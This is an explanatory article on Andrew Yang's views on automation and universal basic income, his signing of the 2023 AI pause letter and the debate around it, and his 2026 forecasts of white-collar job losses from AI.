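# Andrew Yang, the 2023 AI pause letter and his views on AI risk

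## Automation, basic income and AI regulation in Yang's 2020 campaign

Andrew Yang (born 1975) is an American businessman and politician who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and co-founded the centrist Forward Party in 2021. He ran the test-preparation company Manhattan Prep from 2006 and, according to VentureBeat (2019), started Venture for America, a fellowship programme that trains young entrepreneurs to build businesses in American cities, after the education company Kaplan bought his firm in 2009. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, made by OpenAI, is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training such a program means running enormous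 amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve.

Yang had been warning about AI for five years by then, though mostly about what it would do to employment.

### From lost jobs to a dividend

Yang made the case at length in his book *The War on Normal People* (2018) and more briefly in the Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018). He said American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million to 12 million between 2000 and 2015, and that automation accounted for 80 percent of the loss, or some four million jobs. He expected automation to replace truck drivers too. There were 3.5 million of them, with an average age of 49, and he estimated that replacing them would save $168 billion a year. Clerical work, retail, food service, trucking and manufacturing together employed about half the workforce, and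 he thought employment in all five would shrink.

Yang doubted the usual reply to fears about automation, that technology will change jobs and create others as it has before. NPR's *Do Robots Or Trade Threaten American Workers More?* (2019) gave the example of bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived. But the new companies Yang had seen in Detroit, Cleveland and St. Louis typically hired a few engineers and graduates, and had little to offer people with only a high-school education. He had no faith in retraining either. His campaign's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* cites a federal programme for displaced factory workers in which only 37 percent of participants were working in the field they had retrained for.

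An unemployment rate near 4 percent was hard to reconcile with Yang's warnings about automation. He called it misleading and pointed to labour-force participation, the share of adults who have work or are looking for it, which was about 63 percent, its lowest in decades. But participation also falls when a population ages, so the figure alone is weak evidence of automation.

Finally, Yang argued that the public would get a share of the gains only if the government taxed transactions and sent the proceeds to citizens. Large technology companies were skilled at avoiding income tax, he told the Carnegie Council, and self-driving trucks would have no drivers to pay it. He called the payment a "dividend" because he saw citizens as the country's shareholders. He rejected the label of socialism, since the state would not take over any companies. He also didn't think cash could replace work, and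 wanted a second currency, a "digital social credit", that people would earn by coaching children, volunteering or caring for relatives.

### The terms of the Freedom Dividend

The Freedom Dividend was a form of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every adult with no work or income test. The final version would have paid $1,000 a month to each US citizen over 18, while earlier versions stopped at age 64. Fox Business' *Democratic presidential hopeful wants to give citizens $1,000 a month* reported the age limit and Yang's cost estimate of $2 trillion a year, and VentureBeat still reported the age limit in May 2019.

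People already on welfare had to choose between their existing benefits and the $1,000. That choice was a revision to the plan. Financial Advisor reported that Yang had to work out during the campaign what to do about poor people who would otherwise lose food stamps and similar help. Retirees would keep Social Security and disabled veterans would keep their payments, both on top of the dividend. Workers who had earned disability insurance through their contributions could add the $1,000 to it, but only if they gave up Supplemental Security Income, the means-tested payment that many disabled people also receive.

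Most of the new money was to come from a 10% value-added tax (VAT), about half the European average. A VAT is like a sales tax collected in stages. Cooney (2019), in *How would Andrew Yang give Americans $1,000 per month?*, uses a T-shirt as an example. A supplier sells fabric for $5 plus 50 cents of VAT, which it passes to the government. The clothing company sells the finished shirt to a store for $10 plus $1 of VAT, and gets back the 50 cents it paid. The store sells the shirt for $20 plus $2 of VAT, and gets back its $1. The government ends up with $2, a tenth of the $20 price. The tax appealed to Yang, who had Amazon in mind, because a company that reports no profit still owes VAT on its sales.

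### Whether the money added up

In the first Democratic debate, on 27 June 2019, a moderator said the plan would cost $3.2 trillion a year and asked Yang how he would pay for it. Yang answered that a VAT at half the European level would raise "over 800 billion" and that the spending it financed would feed back into the economy (The American Presidency Project, *Democratic Candidates Debate in Miami, Florida*, 2019).

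$800 billion would cover a little over a quarter of the plan's cost. In *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank, Pomerleau multiplied 236 million adult citizens by $12,000 and got $2.8 trillion a year. *Would a 10% VAT Pay for a $1,000 per Month UBI?*, a fact-check by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), used a round $3 trillion and rated the claim that a 10% VAT could pay for the plan "Likely False". It estimated that the VAT would raise between about $600 billion and $1.3 trillion, depending on how much of the economy the tax reached, so even the highest estimate would cover less than half the cost.

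The campaign also planned to use other sources of money, so it is fairer to test the whole list. The table compares the campaign's figures with Pomerleau's, in billions of dollars a year.

| Source of money | Yang campaign | Pomerleau |
|---|---|---|
| 10% VAT | 800 | 952 |
| Overlap with existing benefits | 500–600 | 151 |
| Savings on emergency rooms, prisons and homelessness | 100–200 or more | not included |
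| Economic growth | 800–900 | −124 |
| Taxes on high earners, financial trades and carbon | the remainder | about 340 |

Pomerleau's estimate for the VAT is higher than Yang's, so the VAT was not the plan's weak point. The campaign's own figures total between $2.2 and $2.5 trillion before the last row, and adding Pomerleau's $340 billion for that row means the plan either nearly balances or just balances. With Pomerleau's figures in every row, the plan falls about $1.5 trillion short each year. Nearly all of the difference comes from the benefits and growth rows.

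The campaign relied on a projection by the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, that the dividend would enlarge the economy by $2.5 trillion. Yang told the Carnegie Council that the government gets back about 25 percent of any growth as revenue. A quarter of $2.5 trillion is $625 billion, well below the $800 to $900 billion his campaign counted on. Pomerleau expected output to end up 3 percent lower, because the new taxes would reduce the reward for an extra hour of work and people would work somewhat less. He accepted that the payments might boost the economy in the short term, but argued that a permanent programme needs permanent revenue. His balanced version of the plan paid $750 a month and needed a 22 percent VAT.

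The Basic Income Earth Network defended the plan by arguing that the headline cost of $2.8 trillion is misleading, because rich households would pay back more in tax than they received. That is a good point about the burden on households, and a reason not to treat the $2.8 trillion as money lost to the public. But it doesn't reduce the deficit of $1.5 trillion that Pomerleau estimated, because he had already counted all of those taxes.

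### Who would gain

A flat tax on spending takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, since poor households spend more of what they earn. Dorothy Brown, a tax scholar at Emory University, told Cooney that a VAT on everything takes money from the people the plan is meant to help.

The dividend changes that sum a good deal. Suppose businesses pass the whole VAT on in prices and that it covers everything. A person who receives $12,000 a year and spends *S* dollars on taxed goods is then better off by

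12,000 − 0.10 × *S*

which reaches zero at *S* = $120,000. Someone who spends $30,000 comes out $9,000 ahead. Someone who spends $200,000 loses $8,000. The campaign used the $120,000 figure itself and regarded it as a worst case, because it planned to exempt groceries and clothing and expected sellers to absorb part of the tax. (Exemptions also cost revenue. Pomerleau's $952 billion assumes a tax on all goods and services.)

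The formula applies only to people who get the full $12,000 on top of what they already had. In 2018 Yang gave the example of a person with $700 a month in benefits. That person gains $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, by switching to the dividend, so the break-even point drops to $36,000 of taxed spending. A person who keeps benefits worth more than $1,000 a month gets no dividend and still pays the higher prices. This group was probably small. The Week's *Andrew Yang's UBI problem* cited an analysis by Max Ghenis of the UBI Center, a research group, in which most people on welfare ended up with at least 5 percent more cash, including at least 85 percent of those earning under $10,000. Pomerleau's balanced version would have been much harder on middle-income people. With $9,000 a year and a 22 percent VAT, the break-even point is about $41,000.

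The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group, had a harsher objection to basic income in general. According to its analysis, reported by Axios (2019), a basic income that replaces existing programmes moves money meant for the poorest up the income scale. Yang's choice rule weakens this objection, since nobody had to give up a benefit worth more than the cash. Others on the left disliked his value-added tax. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, which funded a cash trial in Stockton, California, told Financial Advisor that her group would favour something like a wealth tax. The group also wanted to limit payments to people who need them. On its *Value-Added Tax* page, the Yang campaign agreed with a wealth tax "in spirit" but said that almost every European country to try one had repealed it.

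Economists interviewed in *Andrew Yang's universal basic income proposal, explained* (Jacobson, 2019) disagreed about whether people would stop working. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University thought it was common sense that people would work much less. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania had reviewed studies of unconditional payments, such as Alaska's oil dividend and casino payments to members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee, and found that they reduced work slightly or not at all. Her evidence deserves more weight than Caplan's intuition, although those programmes did not come with a new national tax. Roger Noll of Stanford preferred to expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers, because he thought that could pass. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had donated to Yang and held fundraisers for him, told Financial Advisor that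 "It's not a policy that I would implement today".

### Automation or trade

All of this assumed that automation was already destroying jobs on a large scale. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this at the 15 October 2019 debate, saying bad trade policy was the main cause of job losses. Yang responded by citing self-service kiosks and self-driving trucks. His campaign sent reporters a 2017 Ball State University study that attributed nearly 88 percent of manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2010 to productivity gains and about 13 percent to trade.

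The study is weaker evidence than Yang suggested. Michael Hicks, who co-wrote the study, told NPR that productivity is not the same as automation, because it also rises when workers are better educated or a factory is better organised. *What's the manufacturing job killer, automation or trade?* (Greenberg, 2019) reported a more basic objection from Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre. For the computer industry, the study's method attributed five times as many job losses to productivity as the industry had actually suffered, a result she called "absurd". Houseman argued that fast-improving computers had inflated the productivity figures for manufacturing as a whole, and that American factories had bought fairly few robots.

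Direct estimates of the causes of manufacturing job losses pointed towards trade. David Autor of MIT and his co-authors attributed up to 40 percent of the losses between 2000 and 2007 to competition from China. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney of the University of Maryland estimated that industrial robots had eliminated about 1.1 million jobs, and Chinese imports roughly twice that. The Associated Press sided with Yang in a fact-check, saying that economists mostly blame automation. Kearney said this "strikes me as incorrect", according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Melissa Kearney and Katharine Abraham's paper featured in The Hill*.

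Yang's 80 percent was almost certainly too high for the period he was talking about, but it is harder to say by how much. Robots are only one kind of automation, and Teresa Fort, an economist at Dartmouth, told Greenberg that automation and trade cannot be separated as causes, because technology makes offshoring possible and foreign competition pushes firms to buy technology. The trade figures are also disputed. Civitas Outlook's *Did 'China Shock' Throw Millions of Americans Out of Work?* (2025) argued that the US Treasury secretary's figure of 3.7 million jobs lost to China was too large by a factor of at least two to four.

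If machines had been replacing people quickly in 2019, output per worker should have been climbing fast, but BloombergQuint's *Andrew Yang's Math on the Robot Takeover Doesn't Check Out* pointed out that it had stagnated even in manufacturing. The same article accepted that AI might yet do to services what machine tools did to the assembly line, and had no objection to proposing a basic income as insurance against that. Autor also told NPR that automation could matter as much as trade or more in the long run. Yang's forecast could therefore still come true, even though the history he used to support it was doubtful.

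### A department for AI

*Department of Technology*, a less-known page of Yang's campaign site, treated AI as a danger in its own right. It warned that technology could disrupt economies, ruin lives and even "destroy humanity", and cited the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk on that last danger. It added that the people developing new technology do not fully understand how it works or where it is heading. Still, it said that innovation "shouldn't be stopped, but it should be monitored and analyzed", so that society does not pass "a point of no return".

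Yang proposed a new federal department, led by a cabinet secretary, to do the monitoring and lead the regulation of technology. It would be based in Silicon Valley and focus on AI at first. Its staff would follow new developments, assess risks, write guidance and work with leading technology firms to look for emerging threats. One of the stated goals was to keep threats to humanity from developing "without oversight". The page includes no licensing scheme or power to halt a project, so the proposal fell short of the pause Yang endorsed in 2023.

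Yang's other remarks on AI at the time show why he might have hesitated to go further. He told VentureBeat in May 2019 that the United States had to avoid an AI arms race with China by keeping "a spot at the leadership table". He suggested that the government put money into AI companies in return for seeing what they were building. He said Washington had been "flying blind" since 1995, when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on new technology.

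The department never became a main theme of the campaign. The Yang campaign's November 2019 press release, *Yang Unveils Sweeping Tech Policy, Underscores Data as a Property Right*, mentions it in half a sentence beside the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, while data ownership, children's screen time and disinformation have their own sections. After the campaign, the Forward Party's site carried a version of the idea, with a paragraph on AI from the 2020 page under Yang's name. The party's department would likewise regulate the technology sector. It would also make sure other departments had the technical knowledge they needed, and the party wanted the department's salaries raised to compete with offers from private firms.

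## Why Yang signed the pause letter, and the case against it

The United States still had no Department of Technology when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within days, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, had its pause letter ready. The letter is dated 22 March, and the press reported it on 29 March.

### What FLI asked for

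FLI wanted an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

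Most AI work could have continued under the pause. Companies could have kept selling and improving their existing models, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was addressing only "a very small pool of actors". Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested applying the pause to training runs above some threshold of total computation. Computation is only a proxy for ability, but inspectors can at least check it by counting chips.

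FLI also wanted measures that would outlast the pause. These included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and the largest pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for safety research, and "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic and political disruption.

Much of this was close to what Yang had campaigned on. One of the letter's questions was whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", which was roughly the theme of his 2020 run. Another was about machines spreading propaganda, and his 2019 technology plan had a section on disinformation. A third, about losing control of civilisation, resembles the "point of no return" on his Department of Technology page, and the regulators FLI wanted resemble the department itself. Yang was much less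 attached to the remaining question, whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and FLI, unlike Yang, did not propose a basic income.

### The signature

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, so the wording is not Yang's.

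The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn reported on it on 29 March, 27,565 on 5 May, and 31,810 at the latest count on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) site. Yang is eighth on FLI's list of prominent signatories, and his entry includes his position as co-chair of the Forward Party and his 2020 candidacy.

A name on the early list was weak evidence that the person had signed. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Sam Altman's name had briefly appeared on the list, and that TIME could not verify every signature. FLI admitted that people had maliciously added false names before it was ready to publish, and said it had since made sure that the names at the top were genuine.

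Yang confirmed his own signature on the programme *Cavuto: Coast to Coast*, saying that Elon Musk was "spot on in calling for a pause" and "that's why I joined him in that letter". Fox Business' *Former presidential candidate warns AI could 'destroy us'* gives the day of the broadcast only as a Monday. It was probably 17 or 24 April 2023, because the article places the letter in the previous month and quotes Musk's interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, which began airing on 17 April.

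### Yang's reasons

Yang's main argument on Fox Business was about competition. He said technology companies have an incentive "to go as fast as possible" because they are in a race, and that in a race "bad things are likely to happen". A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so it has a reason to keep going even if its managers would rather be careful. FLI made the same argument, and believed that the laboratories themselves would welcome a pause if all of them had to observe it. Musk illustrated this pressure when he announced a competing system a few weeks after signing the letter, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023).

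Yang gave his other reasons in a Fortune interview, *'You can't trust A.I.'*, published on 27 April (Vanham, 2023). He said that even developers sometimes cannot explain how an AI system reached a result, so a company that uses one can only "hope for the best". (Nobody can read the numbers inside a trained model the way a programmer reads ordinary code.) Simeon Campos, who runs the safety start-up SaferAI, gave Perrigo much the same reason for signing.

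Yang also worried about jobs. He thought that companies could use GPT-4 to replace the 2 million Americans who work in call centres, that millions of people could lose their jobs, and that GPT-5 might make "a lot of education" obsolete. He didn't expect employers to prevent this, since companies "are not in the business of employing lots of people". He thought the government had a duty to protect workers, but told Fox Business that it was "decades behind this curve". He wanted a body dedicated to AI, and wanted the six-month pause to be used for "meaningful conversations" about AI's effects.

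Besides these economic harms, Yang worried about catastrophic harms from people misusing AI. He said on Fox Business that AI could "destroy us at the high end", which sounds like a prediction of human extinction, but when a friend asked him for the worst that could happen, he named "unwarranted military conflict", mass identity theft, and phone calls that imitate the voices of people's relatives. He gave bankers a similar list later that year, adding a "total erosion of truth", according to American Banker's *AI could cause a 'total erosion of truth'*. He also told them he did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task, was about to arrive and "displace the species".

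Some of that misuse was hard to blame on AI in 2023. American Banker noted that US authorities had received 5.2 million reports of fraud, identity theft and related crimes in 2022, up from 330,000 in 2001, so most of the growth came before the new language models. Identity theft reports were lower in 2022 than in 2020.

The pause was also poorly suited to many of the harms on Yang's list. Criminals and call-centre managers could have kept using GPT-4 during the six months, because FLI wanted to stop only the training of stronger systems. A pause would have delayed whatever GPT-5 would add. The letter's lasting measures, such as liability, watermarks and regulators, were the parts relevant to the harms Yang thought GPT-4 could already cause.

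### From monitoring to a pause

In his 2020 campaign, Yang had wanted innovation "monitored and analyzed", not stopped. Signing the letter was a smaller change than it looks, because FLI would have left most AI research alone and the department meant to do the monitoring did not exist. If nobody can monitor a fast-moving technology, it makes sense to ask for time to set up a monitor.

Six months is very little time to set up a federal agency, though, and Yang himself told the bankers that he did not expect one soon. By his own estimate, the pause would probably have ended before the monitoring began.

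Yang's earlier remarks about China are harder to reconcile with the pause. In a November 2019 debate he said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", and that China had more data and a government spending billions on AI (VentureBeat's *Buttigieg and Yang say AI is essential to U.S. national security*). A pause that bound only American companies would have risked the lead he wanted the country to keep. Yang did not raise China in the Fortune interview, and Fox Business did not quote him on it.

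### China and enforcement

His critics raised the problem of competition from China. The Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Google, Cisco and eBay, warned against "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023). In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023), written for the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey doubted that China's government or its developers would agree to stop. He also thought American and European laboratories were more likely to develop powerful AI safely than those under an authoritarian government.

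FLI replied that nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. The first point will persuade only people who think the next generation of models might be uncontrollable, and Yang did not go that far in his own remarks. The second is reasonable for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter called for a pause of "at least" that long.

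Andrew Ng is a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, the method behind language models. In April, he argued in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) that a pause would be unworkable at home too unless governments intervened, and that intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. Kahn reported that Ng had already written on Twitter that it was "awful innovation policy" for governments to pause technologies they don't understand.

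Yang and Ng agreed that the government did not understand AI but drew opposite conclusions. Yang's argument is stronger for starting a pause, because officials can enforce a limit on computation without knowing much about how a model works. They would need to know much more to decide when to lift it.

Ng's other practical objection was that six months would make little difference to what he called a "decades-long journey toward AGI". FLI said the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, and that the proposal could help build the political will for it. That position is coherent, but it means most of the benefit would have come from the political effort rather than the pause itself. Ng's timescale was also open to dispute, since Perrigo reported that GPT-4 had led researchers to "slash their expectations" of how long AGI would take.

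### Trial and error

Bailey's deeper objection was to the letter's condition that laboratories develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". He took this as a demand for nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. He cited failed predictions that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that world oil production would peak in 2006. Two other failed predictions he cited were close to Yang's own forecasts about automation. One was that microelectronics would increase unemployment, and the other was that 10 million driverless cars would be on the roads by the time he wrote.

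Bailey preferred trial and error. He pointed to OpenAI's stated policy of releasing weaker versions first and learning from them, so that it never has just "one shot to get it right". A moratorium, he argued, would delay large benefits and do little for safety. Yang did not dispute the benefits. In POLITICO's *5 questions for Andrew Yang* (2023) he said AI was cutting some drug research from years to months or weeks, and that people were underestimating what it would do for medicine. (Whether a pause would have held up that research is another question, since FLI's limit applied only to the largest training runs.)

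FLI cited research on recombinant DNA as a precedent. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. Biotechnology then made huge progress. The precedent shows that a field can stop and start again, though the AI companies of 2023 faced commercial pressure that academic biologists mostly did not.

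A more direct answer to Bailey came a year after the letter from Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), he argued that "the time to hit the car brakes" is before the front wheels are over the cliff. His point is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. Most of the harms Yang listed, such as fraud and lost jobs, are bad but correctable, at least for society as a whole. Bailey's argument is therefore fairly strong against Yang's case for a pause, except on war, and weaker against people who expect AI to escape human control.

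### Hype and present harms

Some critics of the AI companies disliked the letter too. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained that it fed the hype about AI. The letter's first footnote cites a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models, but she wrote on Twitter that those dangers were about the concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the natural environment and to the supply of reliable information, and had never been about "too powerful A.I." Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was more concerned that existing models, newly connected to the internet, would make mistakes that harmed people financially or physically. He said that neither mass unemployment nor extinction was the real danger.

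The Future of Life Institute answered that it also cared about present harms and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". In response to the charge of hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how close AGI was, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. The criticism fits Yang poorly, because he worried about fraud and false information, as Bender and Narayanan did, and didn't think AGI was near. He disagreed with Narayanan mainly about jobs.

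### Why stop at GPT-4?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, was more sympathetic. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*, he named Yang among the signatories and wrote that treating AI with extreme caution was "far from absurd". One major human tragedy caused by a generative model might have been enough to win him over. But first he wanted the signatories to explain whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier.

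Yang could easily answer the last objection, as he had been warning about AI for years and called GPT-4 the most impactful AI technology there was. The comparison with the printing press is much harder for him to answer. New means of communication have always helped fraudsters and propagandists, and machines have often put people out of work, so these harms don't set AI apart. His remark that developers can't explain their own systems does more to set it apart, because printers understood their presses. He could also have argued that AI was spreading faster than earlier inventions, and in the Fortune interview he did stress how quickly it was advancing.

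One academic told Aaronson that researchers kept having to throw away their work on the safety of one model because the next had come out. Aaronson joked that a six-month pause might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. FLI did explain the timing of the pause. It wrote in the letter "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems.

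Nobody gave a good answer about when to end the pause. FLI set a standard of proof, "beyond a reasonable doubt", but no test for meeting it, and Yang's "meaningful conversations" have no natural end. FLI's September 2025 statement is a little more specific. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

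Aaronson thought that those who agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, did have consistent answers. They think AI differs from the printing press because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that it will be safe to continue only when people can explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. But Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected those who had signed and that six months "would be better than no moratorium", but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted to stop the training of larger systems altogether, using military force against data centres if necessary.

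FLI conceded part of this when it said the work would take more than six months, and it did not expect its signatories to agree on everything. Yang's views were very different from Yudkowsky's. Someone who doubts that AI will soon "displace the species" has no reason to risk a war to stop it, but also can't give Yudkowsky's answer to the question about the printing press.

### What followed

No laboratory paused. A year later, Aguirre wrote that the companies had "if anything" sped up and were making vast investments in infrastructure to train even larger systems. This fits Yang's argument about the race and supports Ng's prediction that a pause would not work without governments.

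Aguirre considered the public debate the letter's achievement and described a "flurry of regulatory activity" in the months after the letter. President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share their safety test results with the government. At a summit in Britain, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on safe AI. The European Parliament passed the EU AI Act, which Aguirre called the first comprehensive legal framework for AI.

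It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The AI Act had been in preparation for some time, and Vanham was already calling it "imminent" in April 2023. Aguirre did not claim that the letter caused any of these measures. He wrote that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned", that companies faced almost no legal liability when people used their systems to harm others, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

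## Yang's forecasts of job loss from AI, and the evidence

Fear of mass unemployment was one of Yang's reasons for signing the pause letter, and it remains central to what he says about AI. During his 2020 campaign, he claimed that one in three American workers would lose their jobs within 12 years, according to *Radical Proposal* (2021), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. That would be about 50 million people by the early 2030s, which are still several years away.

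Yang did not foresee which jobs would go first. On the campaign trail he talked mainly about truck drivers, shop workers and factory towns, but the language models that followed were better suited to the work of programmers and paralegals. The hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork raised this with him in *Tim Cook's Legacy + The Future of U.B.I. With Andrew Yang* (2026). Yang pointed out that his 2018 book had a chapter on white-collar jobs, but agreed that he had not campaigned on them. He wondered whether he would have campaigned on them even if he had known, since graduates who can't get office jobs make a less sympathetic cause.

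### "The End of the Office"

In February 2026, Yang made a far more urgent forecast in *The End of the Office*, a post on his Substack newsletter. He wrote that AI would put millions of white-collar workers out of work in the next 12 to 18 months. He reached this conclusion after two events. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just released add-ons for legal, financial and marketing work, and a relative of his had used AI to build a website in minutes, a job that used to take a designer days.

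He also forecast a larger, slower loss, expecting the number of white-collar workers in the United States to fall by 20 to 50 percent "in the next several years". There are about 70 million of them, so 14 to 35 million jobs would go. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if everyone who lost a job kept looking for work and none found it, the unemployment rate would rise by about 8 to 21 percentage points.

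Yang thought middle managers were most at risk because they had become expensive. He expected new graduates to struggle to find any office work, and dozens or perhaps hundreds of weaker colleges to close. Office districts in New York, Chicago and San Francisco would empty, and those cities would lose tax revenue they use to pay for services elsewhere.

### How the cuts would spread

Yang's forecast, like his argument for the pause, depends on competition. He expects investors to reward a company that uses AI to cut staff with a higher share price, and to punish rivals that keep their staff, so the rivals have to cut too. The losses would then spread to people who work outside offices. Dry cleaners would have fewer shirts to wash, dog walkers would lose clients who are now at home all day, and hairdressers would see their customers less often.

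Yang's main evidence was a conversation with the chief executive of a listed technology company, who was cutting 15 percent of his workers and expected to cut another 20 percent in two years and 20 percent more two years after that. If each cut applies to the people who remain, the share of staff left at the end is

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.544

or about 54 percent. The top of Yang's range is therefore roughly what would happen if every white-collar employer in the country followed this one man's plan and nobody else hired the people they let go.

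In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Prof G Markets, *The AI Job Crisis Andrew Yang Saw Coming*, Yang said about a dozen chief executives had told him similar things. One had cut 30 percent of his staff while revenue tripled, and had come to Yang because he feared what would happen if every company did the same. Yang argued that they had no reason to lie to him in private. That is fair, but executives who seek out Yang to talk about job losses aren't a representative sample, and a cut planned for 2030 may never happen.

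The argument is weakest where it moves from one company to the whole economy. A company that saves on salaries will lower its prices, pay its shareholders more or invest the money, and each of those creates some work. Yang himself told Prof G Markets that the country is badly short of electricians and plumbers. He answers that most of the savings will go to AI companies and people who are already rich, who won't spend the money at the local dry cleaner. He may be right, but we can't tell from chief executives' plans, because they show only the jobs that disappear.

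### Layoffs and what causes them

Yang concedes that some companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, a practice known as "AI washing". A company that hired too many people during the pandemic looks more competent if it says AI has replaced them than if it admits the mistake. Yang told Prof G Markets that many of the layoff announcements were "not entirely accurate".

Oracle, a software company, had just laid off 30,000 people while making a $50 billion bet on AI, and Yang accepted that AI might not have taken over their work. He thought the company had needed their salaries to pay for data centres. If so, they lost their jobs because of spending on AI rather than because it could do their work. Cuts of that kind could stop when the data-centre boom does, so they are poor evidence that office work is ending.

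Yang runs Noble Mobile, a phone carrier that pays customers back for data they don't use, and it may be doing what he warns about. Hoodline's *Andrew Yang's Wild Fix For The AI Jobs Crunch* (2026) reported in June that the company was already using AI in place of entry-level analysts and engineers. But Hoodline produces its articles with AI assistance, and this claim is a paraphrase of a television interview. In the words it quotes, Yang was talking about companies in general when he answered "100%" to a question about whether they were replacing junior staff. If the paraphrase is accurate, the company's use of AI fits his argument that an employer who dislikes the trend will follow it anyway.

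He also said, "the easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet". Layoff figures do not show when a company stops recruiting graduates.

### The sceptics

James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who is optimistic about technology, replied to the forecasts within days. In *The end of work?*, Pethokoukis (2026) called predictions of mass white-collar job losses "a dystopian genre unto themselves" and answered the title's question with "Not yet—maybe not ever". But he accepted that AI would be the central issue of the 2028 election if it automated most office tasks within 18 months.

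Scott Galloway, who co-hosts Prof G Markets and has invested in Noble Mobile, told Yang that without the talk about AI, he would see nothing unusual in the labour market. Unemployment was about 4 percent, low by historical standards. Hiring had slowed but not collapsed, and health care, construction and education were still adding jobs. He thought that AI was mostly making junior workers more productive, which ought to raise their pay, and that new technology had always destroyed some jobs before creating more.

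Yang replied that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and that a couple of hundred thousand Americans had stopped looking. He made the same argument in 2018, and it is no stronger now. His evidence on graduates was better. He said placement rates had collapsed at some computer science programmes that used to place 94 percent of their students in well-paid jobs, and that he had met a UCLA graduate who was driving for Uber after a six-month job search.

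Prof G Markets gave an unemployment rate of 5.6 percent for recent graduates, the highest in more than a decade outside the pandemic. Co-host Ed Elson added that graduates now had a higher unemployment rate than people without degrees, which had never been normal. Language models do the work of a junior analyst far better than that of a roofer, so this pattern is what one would expect if AI were responsible. But the technology companies that hire computer science graduates also overhired during the pandemic, and the effects of AI and overhiring are hard to separate while both are recent.

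### How fast AI is removing jobs

Direct estimates of job losses from AI are all much smaller than Yang's forecast. JPMorgan Chase counted 55,000 job cuts due to AI among the more than 1.2 million cuts in 2025, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang predicts AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs*. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the bank, wrote that AI was "not yet having a material impact on aggregate employment". Tom's Guide's *AI will 'result in the great disemboweling of white-collar jobs'* (2026) put those 55,000 cuts at roughly 0.03 percent of total employment.

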